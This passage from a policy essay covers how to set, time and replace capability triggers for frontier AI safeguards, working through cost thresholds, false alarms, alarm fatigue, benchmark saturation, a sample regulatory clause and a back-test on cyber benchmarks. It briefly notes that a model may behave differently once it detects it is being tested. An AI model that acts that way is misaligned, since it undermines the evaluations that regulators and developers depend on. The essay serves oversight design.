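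Independent review afterwards is probably the easiest practice to adopt. Nobody may change the text of a WHO review committee's report without the committee's consent, and members who disagree can publish their own views. METR had less freedom at Anthropic, which could remove non-public information from METR's findings. WHO's arrangement isn't fully independent either, because the director-general chooses the members. WHO must also periodically study how well Annex 2 is working, even if there has been no disaster. An AI regulator could do the same for its triggers.

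### No laboratory test for danger

Once Congolese scientists used the right test, they found the virus in eight of 13 samples and settled what the disease was. AI evaluators have no test that decisive. Even after months of work with a model, experts may disagree about whether it could help someone make a weapon. Unlike a virus, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

Health officials can count cases and deaths, so their estimate of severity improves as an epidemic goes on. With H1N1, a few weeks of data were enough to suggest that the disease was moderate. An AI developer could get similar data on catastrophic misuse only after a catastrophe had happened.

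WHO can end an emergency when an outbreak subsides, as it did for Zika after less than ten months. A dangerous AI capability doesn't subside like an outbreak. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep using them indefinitely, so the response to an AI trigger may have to last until defences catch up.

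## Setting the level: false alarms, misses and lead time

Safeguards against a dangerous capability can be expensive and may have to stay in place for years, so a drafter has to decide how much evidence should trigger them. A lower trigger level misses fewer dangerous models but stops more harmless ones. A few calculations with invented numbers show how to choose between these errors.

### What each error costs

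Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If a developer acts, for example by halting a release, there is a probability of 1 − p that this is a false alarm. If the developer does nothing, there is a probability of p that this is a miss. Acting costs less on average when:

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Solving for p gives the line above which the developer should act:

p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

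Suppose a needless halt costs $20 million and a miss costs $1 billion. Halting then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 2%. A developer who is 95% sure that a model is harmless should therefore still halt.

The cost of a miss is the harm that acting would have prevented. If safeguards would prevent only 40% of the harm, a miss costs $400 million and the line rises to about 5%. The cost of a false alarm includes whatever good the model would have done. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that red lines set too early "could handicap beneficial development".

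The line also depends on who pays for a miss. If a miss costs society $1 billion but the company expects to pay only $40 million, the company's own line is 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or 33%. This is a good reason for regulators to set the line. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have better incentives than companies to define acceptable risk. Regulators may also want to be stricter about very large accidents than average costs would suggest. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, for example, the acceptable probability of an accident falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

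Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that few do, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from actual practice. They suspect that double counting explains part of the gap, and someone drafting a capability trigger could make the same mistake. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a model with that capability has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. A miss then costs $50 million on average, so the threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or 29%. The 40% chance is above that, so the developer should act. Someone who also multiplies the 40% by 5% counts the 5% twice, gets 2%, and wrongly concludes that the model is far below the threshold.

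### A lower line for reviews

The same method shows how much lower the line for a review can be. Suppose a review costs $200,000, catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly halts 5% of harmless ones, and the developer holds the release until it is finished. Reviewing a harmless model then costs $1.2 million on average, including the occasional needless halt. With the earlier costs for halts and misses, the cheapest choices are:

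- below about 0.13%, or one chance in 750, release the model without a review;
- between 0.13% and 16%, review it first;
- above 16%, halt at once, because the review would miss one dangerous model in ten.

The threshold for a halt rises from 2% to 16% because the developer can now check first. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the same pair of thresholds in medicine: a "test threshold", below which a doctor neither tests nor treats, and a higher "treatment threshold", above which the doctor treats without testing.

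### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. For every 100 models, it flags an average of 4.5 dangerous ones and 19 harmless ones. Only about 19% of its alarms are true, because harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones.

A developer could add a second test with the same error rates and act only if both tests flag a model, or act if either does. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the results per 100 models are as follows, with total costs measured in false alarms:

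| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 19 | 19% | 44 | 29 |
| Both tests agree | 81% | 3.8 | 52% | 51 | 23 |
| Either test | 99% | 34.2 | 13% | 37 | 35 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to act when either test raises an alarm, even though 87% of those alarms are false. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the developer should wait for both tests to agree. The two rules are equally good when a miss is about 34 times as bad.

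METR's template uses an either-test rule for its first screen, so a model that exceeds any one of the benchmark scores moves on to the fuller evaluation. That rule suits a trigger that leads to a review, but each added benchmark brings more false alarms. With five independent tests like the one above, about two-thirds of harmless models would set off at least one.

Real benchmark results are correlated. A model that is good at one technical test tends to be good at others, and a weak scaffold or a habit of refusing can lower its score on all of them. Suppose the second test repeats the first test's result half the time and is independent otherwise. If an alarm requires both tests to trigger, about 27% of alarms are true, compared with 52% if the tests were fully independent. If either test is enough, the rule catches 94.5% of dangerous models instead of 99%.

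The problem is worse if a model recognises that it is being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that if such a model follows a single strategy on every test, all the results depend on that choice. More tests of the same kind can't add much evidence. A developer would probably learn more by combining a benchmark with expert judgement of real work, which is likely to share fewer of the benchmark's flaws.

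### When people stop responding

The cost rule can favour a trigger that is usually wrong, but such a trigger only works if people keep taking its alarms seriously. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8% of them false, about the same share as under the either-test rule.

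Alarm fatigue sets in when staff hear so many alarms that they stop noticing them. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of the research, links the problem to mistrust, slower responses and staff turning alarms down or off.

An AI developer might get a few alarms a year, so tornado warnings are a closer comparison. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different shares of false warnings. Expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher.

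Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual record of false warnings didn't predict whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths are more convincing evidence than survey answers, although Simmons and Sutter could only infer from deaths that people had ignored warnings. False alarms also made up almost 90% of warnings in the average respondent's county, so the survey may have included too few counties with reliable warnings for a good comparison.

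Even moderate alarm fatigue could change which rule is best. Suppose staff respond properly to 95% of true alarms under the one-test rule but only 80% under the either-test rule. They would then act on 85.5% of dangerous models under the first rule and 79% under the second, although the second detects more of them. At an AI company, fatigue would probably appear as pressure to raise the level or hurry through reviews. Publishing what each review found might help, since UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness by warning agencies can reduce scepticism.

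Cutting false alarms also has drawbacks. Lim and colleagues note that the share of tornado warnings that prove false has fallen since 2012, but forecasters also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice.

### How far below the threshold to warn

A trigger has to fire early enough for the developer to prepare. Suppose a developer tests its models every 60 days, takes 20 days to interpret the results and needs 70 more to put safeguards in place. A model just below the early-warning level today won't set off an alarm until the next test, so up to 150 days can pass before the safeguards work. The measured capability keeps growing in that time:

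growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the measured capability doubles every 105 days, it grows about 2.7-fold in 150 days (2^(150 ÷ 105)). To give 150 days of lead time, the early-warning level must therefore be no higher than the threshold divided by 2.7.

The table applies this to an invented threshold at a 400-hour time horizon. The 196-day doubling time is the long-run figure in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The next two doubling times both cover the period since 2023 and come from *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

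| Doubling time | Growth in 150 days | Early-warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019 to 2025) | 1.7-fold | 235 hours |
| 165 days (METR's original tasks) | 1.9-fold | 213 hours |
| 131 days (METR's expanded tasks) | 2.2-fold | 181 hours |
| 105 days (example) | 2.7-fold | 149 hours |
| 52.5 days (twice as fast) | 7.2-fold | 55 hours |

When progress doubles in speed, the required margin is squared. A developer who kept the 149-hour level could have a model at the threshold after 75 days, when staff were still interpreting the test results and had not started on the safeguards. A developer can offset the change exactly by halving the delay, for example by testing every month and building most of the safeguards beforehand. This is often better than lowering the warning level, because almost every new model will trigger a very low one.

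The warning level needs a further margin for measurement error. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for both this error and 2.7-fold growth would lower the warning level to about 65 hours. The extra margin is unnecessary if the drafter set the threshold by comparing with a reference model on the same tasks, because the error would then affect both figures about equally.

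Anthropic's buffer, since abandoned, was a sixfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes about 300 days, but if progress is twice as fast, it takes about 150. METR's template requires a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. If a developer combined this schedule with a sixfold buffer, effective compute could grow fourfold before the next evaluation, leaving room for only 1.5-fold more growth. That would take about 67 days at the slower rate and 34 at the faster one. To guard against this, the template also requires an approved safety argument before the developer scales up a leading model.

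Google DeepMind comes closest to the calculation above. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, the company designs its alert thresholds to fire when a model could reach a critical level before the next assessment. It may test more often or move the alerts if progress makes the buffer too small. This is the right principle, but "may" leaves that decision to the company, and outsiders can't check the buffer because the company doesn't give a number for it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is even vaguer about models that can copy themselves, recommending a threshold "several levels" before that point.

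Requiring confirmation before a trigger fires can use up the lead time it was meant to provide. One of OpenAI's two indicators for Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, sustained for several months. At that pace, a company could produce about three more generations of models during a three-month confirmation period. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both indicators fire too late, and proposes a halt when an independent body measures a time horizon of two months. That threshold would be clearer, but testers would need many tasks that take people two months or more.

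### Who has to prove what

A rule has to specify which part of a test result's range counts. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an upper bound near 60. A 40-hour trigger would have fired if the rule used the upper bound, but not if it used the central estimate. It would also have fired if the rule required the developer to show that the model was below 40 hours.

The cost rule helps to choose among these. When a central estimate reaches the trigger, there is a roughly even chance that the true value is above it, so acting then is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. When the upper end of a 95% range reaches the trigger, that chance is about 2.5%, so acting then is right if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Manufacturers allow for uncertain measurements with guard bands, which are safety margins inside the permitted limits. *A Hybrid Statistical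 Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) treats these bands as approximations to the same cost rule.

The choice also affects how well developers test. A rule that uses the central estimate doesn't penalize a developer for a small, imprecise test, but under an upper-bound rule the test's wide range may set off the trigger. Without a valid test there is no upper bound, so only the requirement to show safety still works. It seems fair to make the developer meet that requirement for the model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points, so the developer shouldn't have to prove those parts of the case alone.

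As tests saturate, both stricter rules eventually fire for every model, so an alarm no longer changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, that probability would be 5% for a flagged model, the same as for an untested one. Acting on every alarm is still prudent if safeguards are justified above a 2% probability of danger, but not if they are so burdensome that the threshold is 10%.

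A trigger that always fires is therefore only as well justified as a permanent safeguard for all models. A permanent halt is hard to defend, so a precautionary halt makes most sense when a better study is under way whose results could lift it.

Even an unsaturated test may never provide enough reassurance about very rare failures. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. Suppose the model fails either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and a tester initially gives the higher rate a 10% probability. The clean result would lower that probability only to about 8%. Cutting the odds tenfold would take about 4,600 clean prompts, or about 460,000 if both failure rates were 100 times lower. A rule that required proof of safety from such a test would never let a model through, so the proof has to come from other evidence, such as a more sensitive test or an argument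 about the safeguards.

### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable, because experts have to judge rare events with little data. Even established industries disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

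One reply is that a developer can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state it. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer who releases a model without safeguards is acting as if the chance of danger were below 2%. The estimate often doesn't have to be precise. If experts' estimates run from 5% to 30%, all of them are above 2% and the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The disagreement does matter if some estimates are as low as 0.5%, and the developer then has a good reason to pay for a review.

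Breaking the estimate into steps can make it harder for a company to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different assessors different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of linked events. But these methods can't supply missing data, and small errors multiply. If five assessors each underestimate a probability by a factor of 1.5, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 7.6.

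The objection is strongest when the possible harm is enormous. If a miss could cost $10 trillion, a $20 million halt is justified whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds two in a million. No available test could show that a model is that safe, so the rule would halt every model. A drafter would then have to compare the harm with the cost of halting all of them, which is far more than $20 million and as hard to estimate as the harm.

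For catastrophic risks, the formula therefore can't set the level by itself. A drafter can still use it to compare rules, by varying how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm and seeing whether the choice of rule changes. In the two-test example, the choice changes only near 34, so people who think a miss is 50 times as bad and people who think it is 500 times as bad can agree to act when either test is positive.

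## Writing the clause so that the measure can be replaced

However carefully a drafter sets a trigger's level, the indicator will probably stop being useful while the danger remains. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats this as a threat to regulation, because a system can win approval with a good score on a saturated test that reveals little about its risks. A drafter can prepare for this by separating a lasting description of the dangerous capability from a dated schedule that lists the indicators, their levels and how to run each test. A named body can then update the schedule without changing the description.

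*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between requirements in legislation, agency regulations and voluntary standards, with each level normally more specific than the one before. The description therefore belongs in legislation, and the schedule in regulations or a standard.

The United States already has a trigger of this kind. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no benchmark. It requires officials to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The word "maintain" means they must keep the process up to date. But the order describes the danger only as "advanced cyber capabilities", which is too vague to show that a later threshold was too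 high. A useful description specifies the attacker, the target and how much help the attacker gets.

A drafter could try to avoid replacing the measure by making it relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition updates automatically, but the number of systems it covers depends on how fast scores are rising, and it can miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one field.

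### When an indicator retires

A headroom rule retires a test once the best models come close to its maximum score. Anyone can apply it to published scores with little effort. The rule should measure headroom from the highest score a model can legitimately earn, which may be below 100%. For example, the first level of CyberGym requires a model to trigger a known flaw in a program, and the security company depthfirst considers that level already saturated below 100%. Its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* explains that some of the remaining failures aren't reliable evidence of what a model can't do.

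A leak rule requires retiring a test when its answers become public or a model recalls them. Experts have to spend time investigating each suspected leak. If the trigger only starts a review, the leaked test could reasonably stay in force until a replacement is ready, because leaks mostly cause false alarms.

An expiry date works like a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed day unless legislators renew it. The date forces someone to look for problems that scores don't reveal, such as a shift from single models to teams of agents. The drawbacks are that someone must regularly decide whether to renew the indicator, and a good test will occasionally be lost. Only the indicator should expire. If the duty expired too, a company could escape it by delaying the renewal.

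A developer can exploit any of these rules to remove an unwelcome test by training a model to saturate it, leaking the answers or lobbying against renewal. The developer's incentive to do so depends on what applies once the test is gone.

### Passing the level to a successor

Evaluators can set the new test's trigger level by running both tests on the same models. Suppose five models score 20%, 35%, 48%, 60% and 80% on the old test, and 3%, 9%, 14%, 22% and 41% on the new one. If the old level was 50%, it caught the last two models, and any new level above 14% and up to 22% would catch the same two. A cautious body would choose 15%, since a needless review does less harm than missing a model that should have been reviewed.

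This method uses only the order of the models, so it avoids the assumptions behind statistical linking, but it gives a range instead of an exact figure. Including more models near the old level narrows the range. If the tests rank the models differently, the body has to decide which test is closer to the description and publish its reasons.

The old and new tests have to be compared while the old one still separates models, so work on a successor should start well before the old test is retired. Developers also withdraw old models, so the clause should require them to keep a few available to evaluators. The main costs are running every test twice and maintaining models that nobody buys.

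Even a test that keeps its name may need this treatment. Tech Jack Solutions warns that published CyberGym scores aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic ran all 1,507 tasks on Mythos Preview, while the paper that introduced the test used 300. A level set on one version shouldn't carry over to the other without a comparison of the two.

### What applies in the gap

Magic has the strictest rule for a period without a usable test. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, if its models passed the coding threshold before it had adequate dangerous-capability evaluations, Magic would halt further model development until the evaluations were ready. This gives Magic a strong reason to build them early. A leading developer with the same rule could have to stop for months because a test was late, which makes the promise burdensome and perhaps hard to keep.

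The technology company G42 presumes the opposite in a narrower case. If its model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a lot of work for developers behind the leader, but it can't help the leader, which has no stronger model to compare its own with.

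A general presumption that the threshold is unmet would burden developers least, but it would give them a reason to delay the successor measure. Expert judgement avoids both presumptions, but experts are slow and expensive, and a panel that never reaches a decision has the same effect as presuming the threshold unmet. It is probably best to presume the threshold met for reviews and cheap safeguards, and to have experts decide on any halt by a fixed date. If each review cost $200,000, an invented figure, ten extra reviews during a gap would cost $2 million.

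Some policies require that a next level always be defined, to prevent gaps. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to define at least one tier of risk that the model has not reached. G42 likewise promises to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one. Neither commitment ensures that anyone can test for the next level.

### Who measures, who declares and who can appeal

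Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who disagrees with a decision has no appeal under it. The lack of an appeal is tolerable because the scheme is voluntary. A trigger that could block a release needs an appeal process, and different parties should run the evaluation, declare the result and hear the appeal.

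Anthropic suggests an agency might have to ask a court for any remedy, with a faster procedure or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. Courts are a good check on an overbearing agency, but a judge may take months to understand the evidence. A clause can limit the harm from this delay by letting the review go ahead during an appeal and suspending only the penalties.

People who think a level is too weak should also be able to object. Since 1946, American administrative law has let interested people petition an agency to amend a rule, and the agency has to explain a refusal. A researcher who finds leaked answers could use a similar right to ask for a test to be retired. Staff would have to spend time on some weak petitions.

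### What to publish, and how often to review it

The American government publishes very little about its trigger. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified and that officials will share it only "as appropriate". The White House also decided not to publish the voluntary framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework covers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

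Secrecy does prevent some gaming, because developers can't train on questions they never see or stop just below a threshold they don't know. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws a related argument from banking, where firms adjusted their business to fit fixed thresholds. It prefers moving thresholds because developers would find it harder to time releases around them. But developers can't prepare safeguards for an unknown threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have quietly raised it. It is better to keep the questions secret and publish the thresholds, test settings, results and every change. The EU's Code already requires a version number, date and explanation for each change to a company's framework.

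OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise to revisit their policies at least once a year, and Microsoft promises to discuss its own every six months. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act for people on online platforms, recommends combining periodic reviews with changes prompted by events such as newly discovered vulnerabilities. A yearly review is probably enough for a capability trigger's description, but the schedule needs one every three months and another soon after any leak, saturation or serious incident.

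### Making each provision harder to game

| Provision | What it prevents | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test sets | Training on the answers | Possibly more than $1 million for 50 long tasks | Models see the questions whenever someone runs the test |
| Fixed effort rules | Low scores from weak tools or refusals | Computation and specialists' time for each model | The rules age as techniques improve |
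| Coverage of internal models | Keeping a dangerous model unreleased and untested | More tests, and more people with access to secret models | The developer decides what counts as a new model |
| Outside evaluators with access | Selective testing and favourable interpretation | About half a person-year for a study like METR's at Anthropic | Developers may choose lenient evaluators |
| Penalties for withheld results | Hiding a bad score | Investigations and court cases | Developers may avoid running informative tests |

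Rules about how much effort goes into testing a model can determine whether a trigger fires. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a comparison in which GPT-4o solved 17.5% of the Cybench hacking tasks with one scaffold but only 10–15% when the scaffold changed. The schedule should therefore specify the number of attempts, the budget and the tools, and require a version of the model that rarely refuses. The EU's Code requires methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", a standard that won't become outdated but leaves room for argument about what qualifies. A drafter can combine the two approaches by setting a fixed minimum and requiring the use of any better published method.

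A determined team can add a lot to a model's score. The co-founder of Armadin, which tests clients' defences with AI, said in an interview that the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). If attackers could do the same, an effort rule based on an afternoon's work would miss the danger. But four weeks of specialist work on every version of every model would be very expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for the full review.

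Testing also has to cover the strongest version of a model, including versions that only employees use. Epoch AI found that tests of an early version of Mythos Preview understated the cyber abilities of the version that outside partners received. Outside access to internal models is feasible, since METR examined the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

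To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones at random. It also proposes penalties that increase with repeated violations and with global revenue. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face the heavier duties. A simpler deterrent is to treat a model as having reached the capability level if its developer withholds the result, which removes most of the benefit of hiding it.

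### A sample clause

The following clause starts a review and doesn't stop a release. "Agency" and "Review Panel" stand for whichever bodies the law names.

1. A developer must begin a full cyber review of any model that may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without expert help.
2. The Agency presumes this ability if a model's strongest version, released or internal, reaches a level in the Schedule. An outside evaluator runs the tests under the Schedule's effort rules.
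3. An indicator retires when a model comes within 10% of its reliable maximum, when its answers leak, or after 12 months unless the Agency renews it.
4. A successor's level must catch every reference model that the old level caught.
5. If no indicator remains in force, or a developer withholds a result, the presumption applies.
6. The Agency may amend the Schedule and must publish its reasons. Any loosening needs the Review Panel's consent and excludes models already tested.
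7. A developer may rebut the presumption before the Panel, but the review continues meanwhile.

The law would also need a rule about which developers it covers, or paragraph 5 would apply to every small model during a gap. Followers could easily rebut the presumption by using G42's comparison to show that their model is weaker than one that has already passed a review.

### Running the clause against past scores

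Cybench, released in August 2024, has 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions. Suppose the schedule had listed Cybench at once, with a level of 50% on single attempts, and the Agency had renewed the listing a year later. Suppose the schedule had also listed METR's time horizon at eight hours, with 16 hours as the reliable maximum, and later added ExploitBench at 50%.

| Indicator | Fires | Retires |
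|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 50% | September 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 55% | February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 scores 100% |
| Time horizon, 8 hours | February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 reaches about 12 hours | May 2026: METR puts Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more |
| ExploitBench, 50% | By 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra scores 100% | The same day, for lack of headroom and a suspected leak |

Cybench would have triggered nothing in its first year. GPT-4o scored 17.5% or lower in 2024, and AI World puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at about 17%. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks tests of dangerous capabilities, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89% in November, one point below the score at which the test would be retired, and Opus 4.6 reached that score about ten weeks later.

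The test conditions for these scores varied. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks and averaged over many trials. AI World describes successive Opus 4 models as scoring in the 60s, 70s and 90s, so the alarm might have come earlier in 2025 with more attempts. The retirement date also depends on effort. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin had concluded that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated", at least for agents with its extra training.

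The September 2025 alarm was probably false, since no public evidence suggests that Sonnet 4.5 could break into well-defended systems without expert help. OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity about five months later. Mythos Preview, which reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in real software, followed in April 2026. Reviewers who started in September would have had about seven months of practice by then, which seems worth a few unnecessary reviews.

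The gap rule would have mattered most in spring 2026. If Cybench had been the only indicator, the schedule would have been empty from February until at least late June, when the testing company Irregular released a harder cyber benchmark. Mythos Preview arrived in the middle of that period, and its developer could have skipped the review under a rule that presumed the threshold unmet. If the time horizon had also been listed, the gap would have lasted only a month or two, and paragraph 5 would have covered it.

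ExploitBench would mostly have confirmed what other evidence showed. Its replacement, built from newer flaws, already has results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but two models are too few to set a new level with much precision.

The back-test benefits from hindsight, because whoever chose the levels already knew the scores. For Cybench, though, any level between 20% and 90% would have fired between February 2025 and February 2026, so the choice within that range would have moved the alarm by a year at most. The retirement and gap rules would have had to work almost immediately afterwards. Cybench lasted less than five months after its alarm and the time horizon about three, so an Agency that reviewed its schedule once a year could easily have missed both retirements.

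### Automatic or discretionary?

An automatic trigger takes effect even when the result is inconvenient, so nobody has to persuade a chief executive to call a model dangerous a week before its launch, or a minister to offend an important company. WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014 shows that such pressure can hold officials back even when they have the relevant numbers. Schuett and colleagues add that specific rules give developers more certainty and are usually cheaper to enforce.

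They object that rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking or worse. They give the example of Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. A discretionary trigger can account for a danger that no test covers, and a developer can't satisfy it by tuning for one score. But it gives less warning of what the law requires, and it works only if the officials are competent and independent.

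*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the choice between the two in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to write because lawmakers settle their content in advance, while standards usually cost more to apply because an adjudicator settles their content afterwards. Suppose a new test costs $1 million to build and $20,000 per model to run, while an expert panel costs $200,000 per model. The test is cheaper once evaluators have used it on six models. If it saturates after four, it will have cost $1.08 million, compared with $800,000 for the panel.

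Rapid saturation therefore favours expert judgement, unless developers share tests. A company that releases four models a year might never recover the cost of building its own test, but a regulator that tests forty a year could recover it in a couple of months. This calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which could easily matter more than either cost.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision while regulators build expertise, and moving towards specific rules later. They assume that developers know more than regulators about safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's work better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that anyone who doubts these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. American nuclear regulators moved the other way, starting with detailed requirements and shifting towards principles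 from the 1990s, after finding the requirements burdensome and unable to prevent major accidents.

For capability triggers, it seems best to start a review automatically and leave its conclusion to judgement. A score is enough to justify reviewing a model, and a mistake at that stage does little harm. Deciding whether to halt a release requires evidence that no current test provides.

### A power to update is also a power to weaken

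*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for thresholds that policymakers can readily update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also supports this, citing the European Commission's power to amend its thresholds. The objection is that a body that can replace a saturated test can also raise a threshold just before a favoured company reaches it. Magic's policy similarly lets the company raise its coding threshold or change its benchmarks if public evidence suggests that more capable models are safe. Its board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers, but the board has an interest in the company's next release.

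The sample clause makes the schedule easier to tighten than to loosen. The Agency can tighten it alone but needs the Panel's consent to loosen it, and a looser level doesn't apply to a model that has already been tested. If the Agency does nothing, indicators expire and the presumption applies, which makes the rule stricter.

Making a trigger hard to loosen also makes mistakes harder to correct. The stock exchanges left their first circuit breakers unchanged for more than eight years, although the triggers had clearly become too sensitive. A deadline would help. For example, the clause could require the Panel to vote on any proposed loosening within 60 days and publish its reasons. An Agency that could tighten triggers without limit might abuse that power, which is why Anthropic wants procedural, judicial and structural safeguards on an agency's discretion. The sample clause limits the potential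 harm from such abuse to a needless review.

No wording protects a trigger from someone with the power to repeal it, as President Trump did with Biden's compute threshold. A public schedule with a record of every change at least lets people see if someone weakens the trigger without repealing it.
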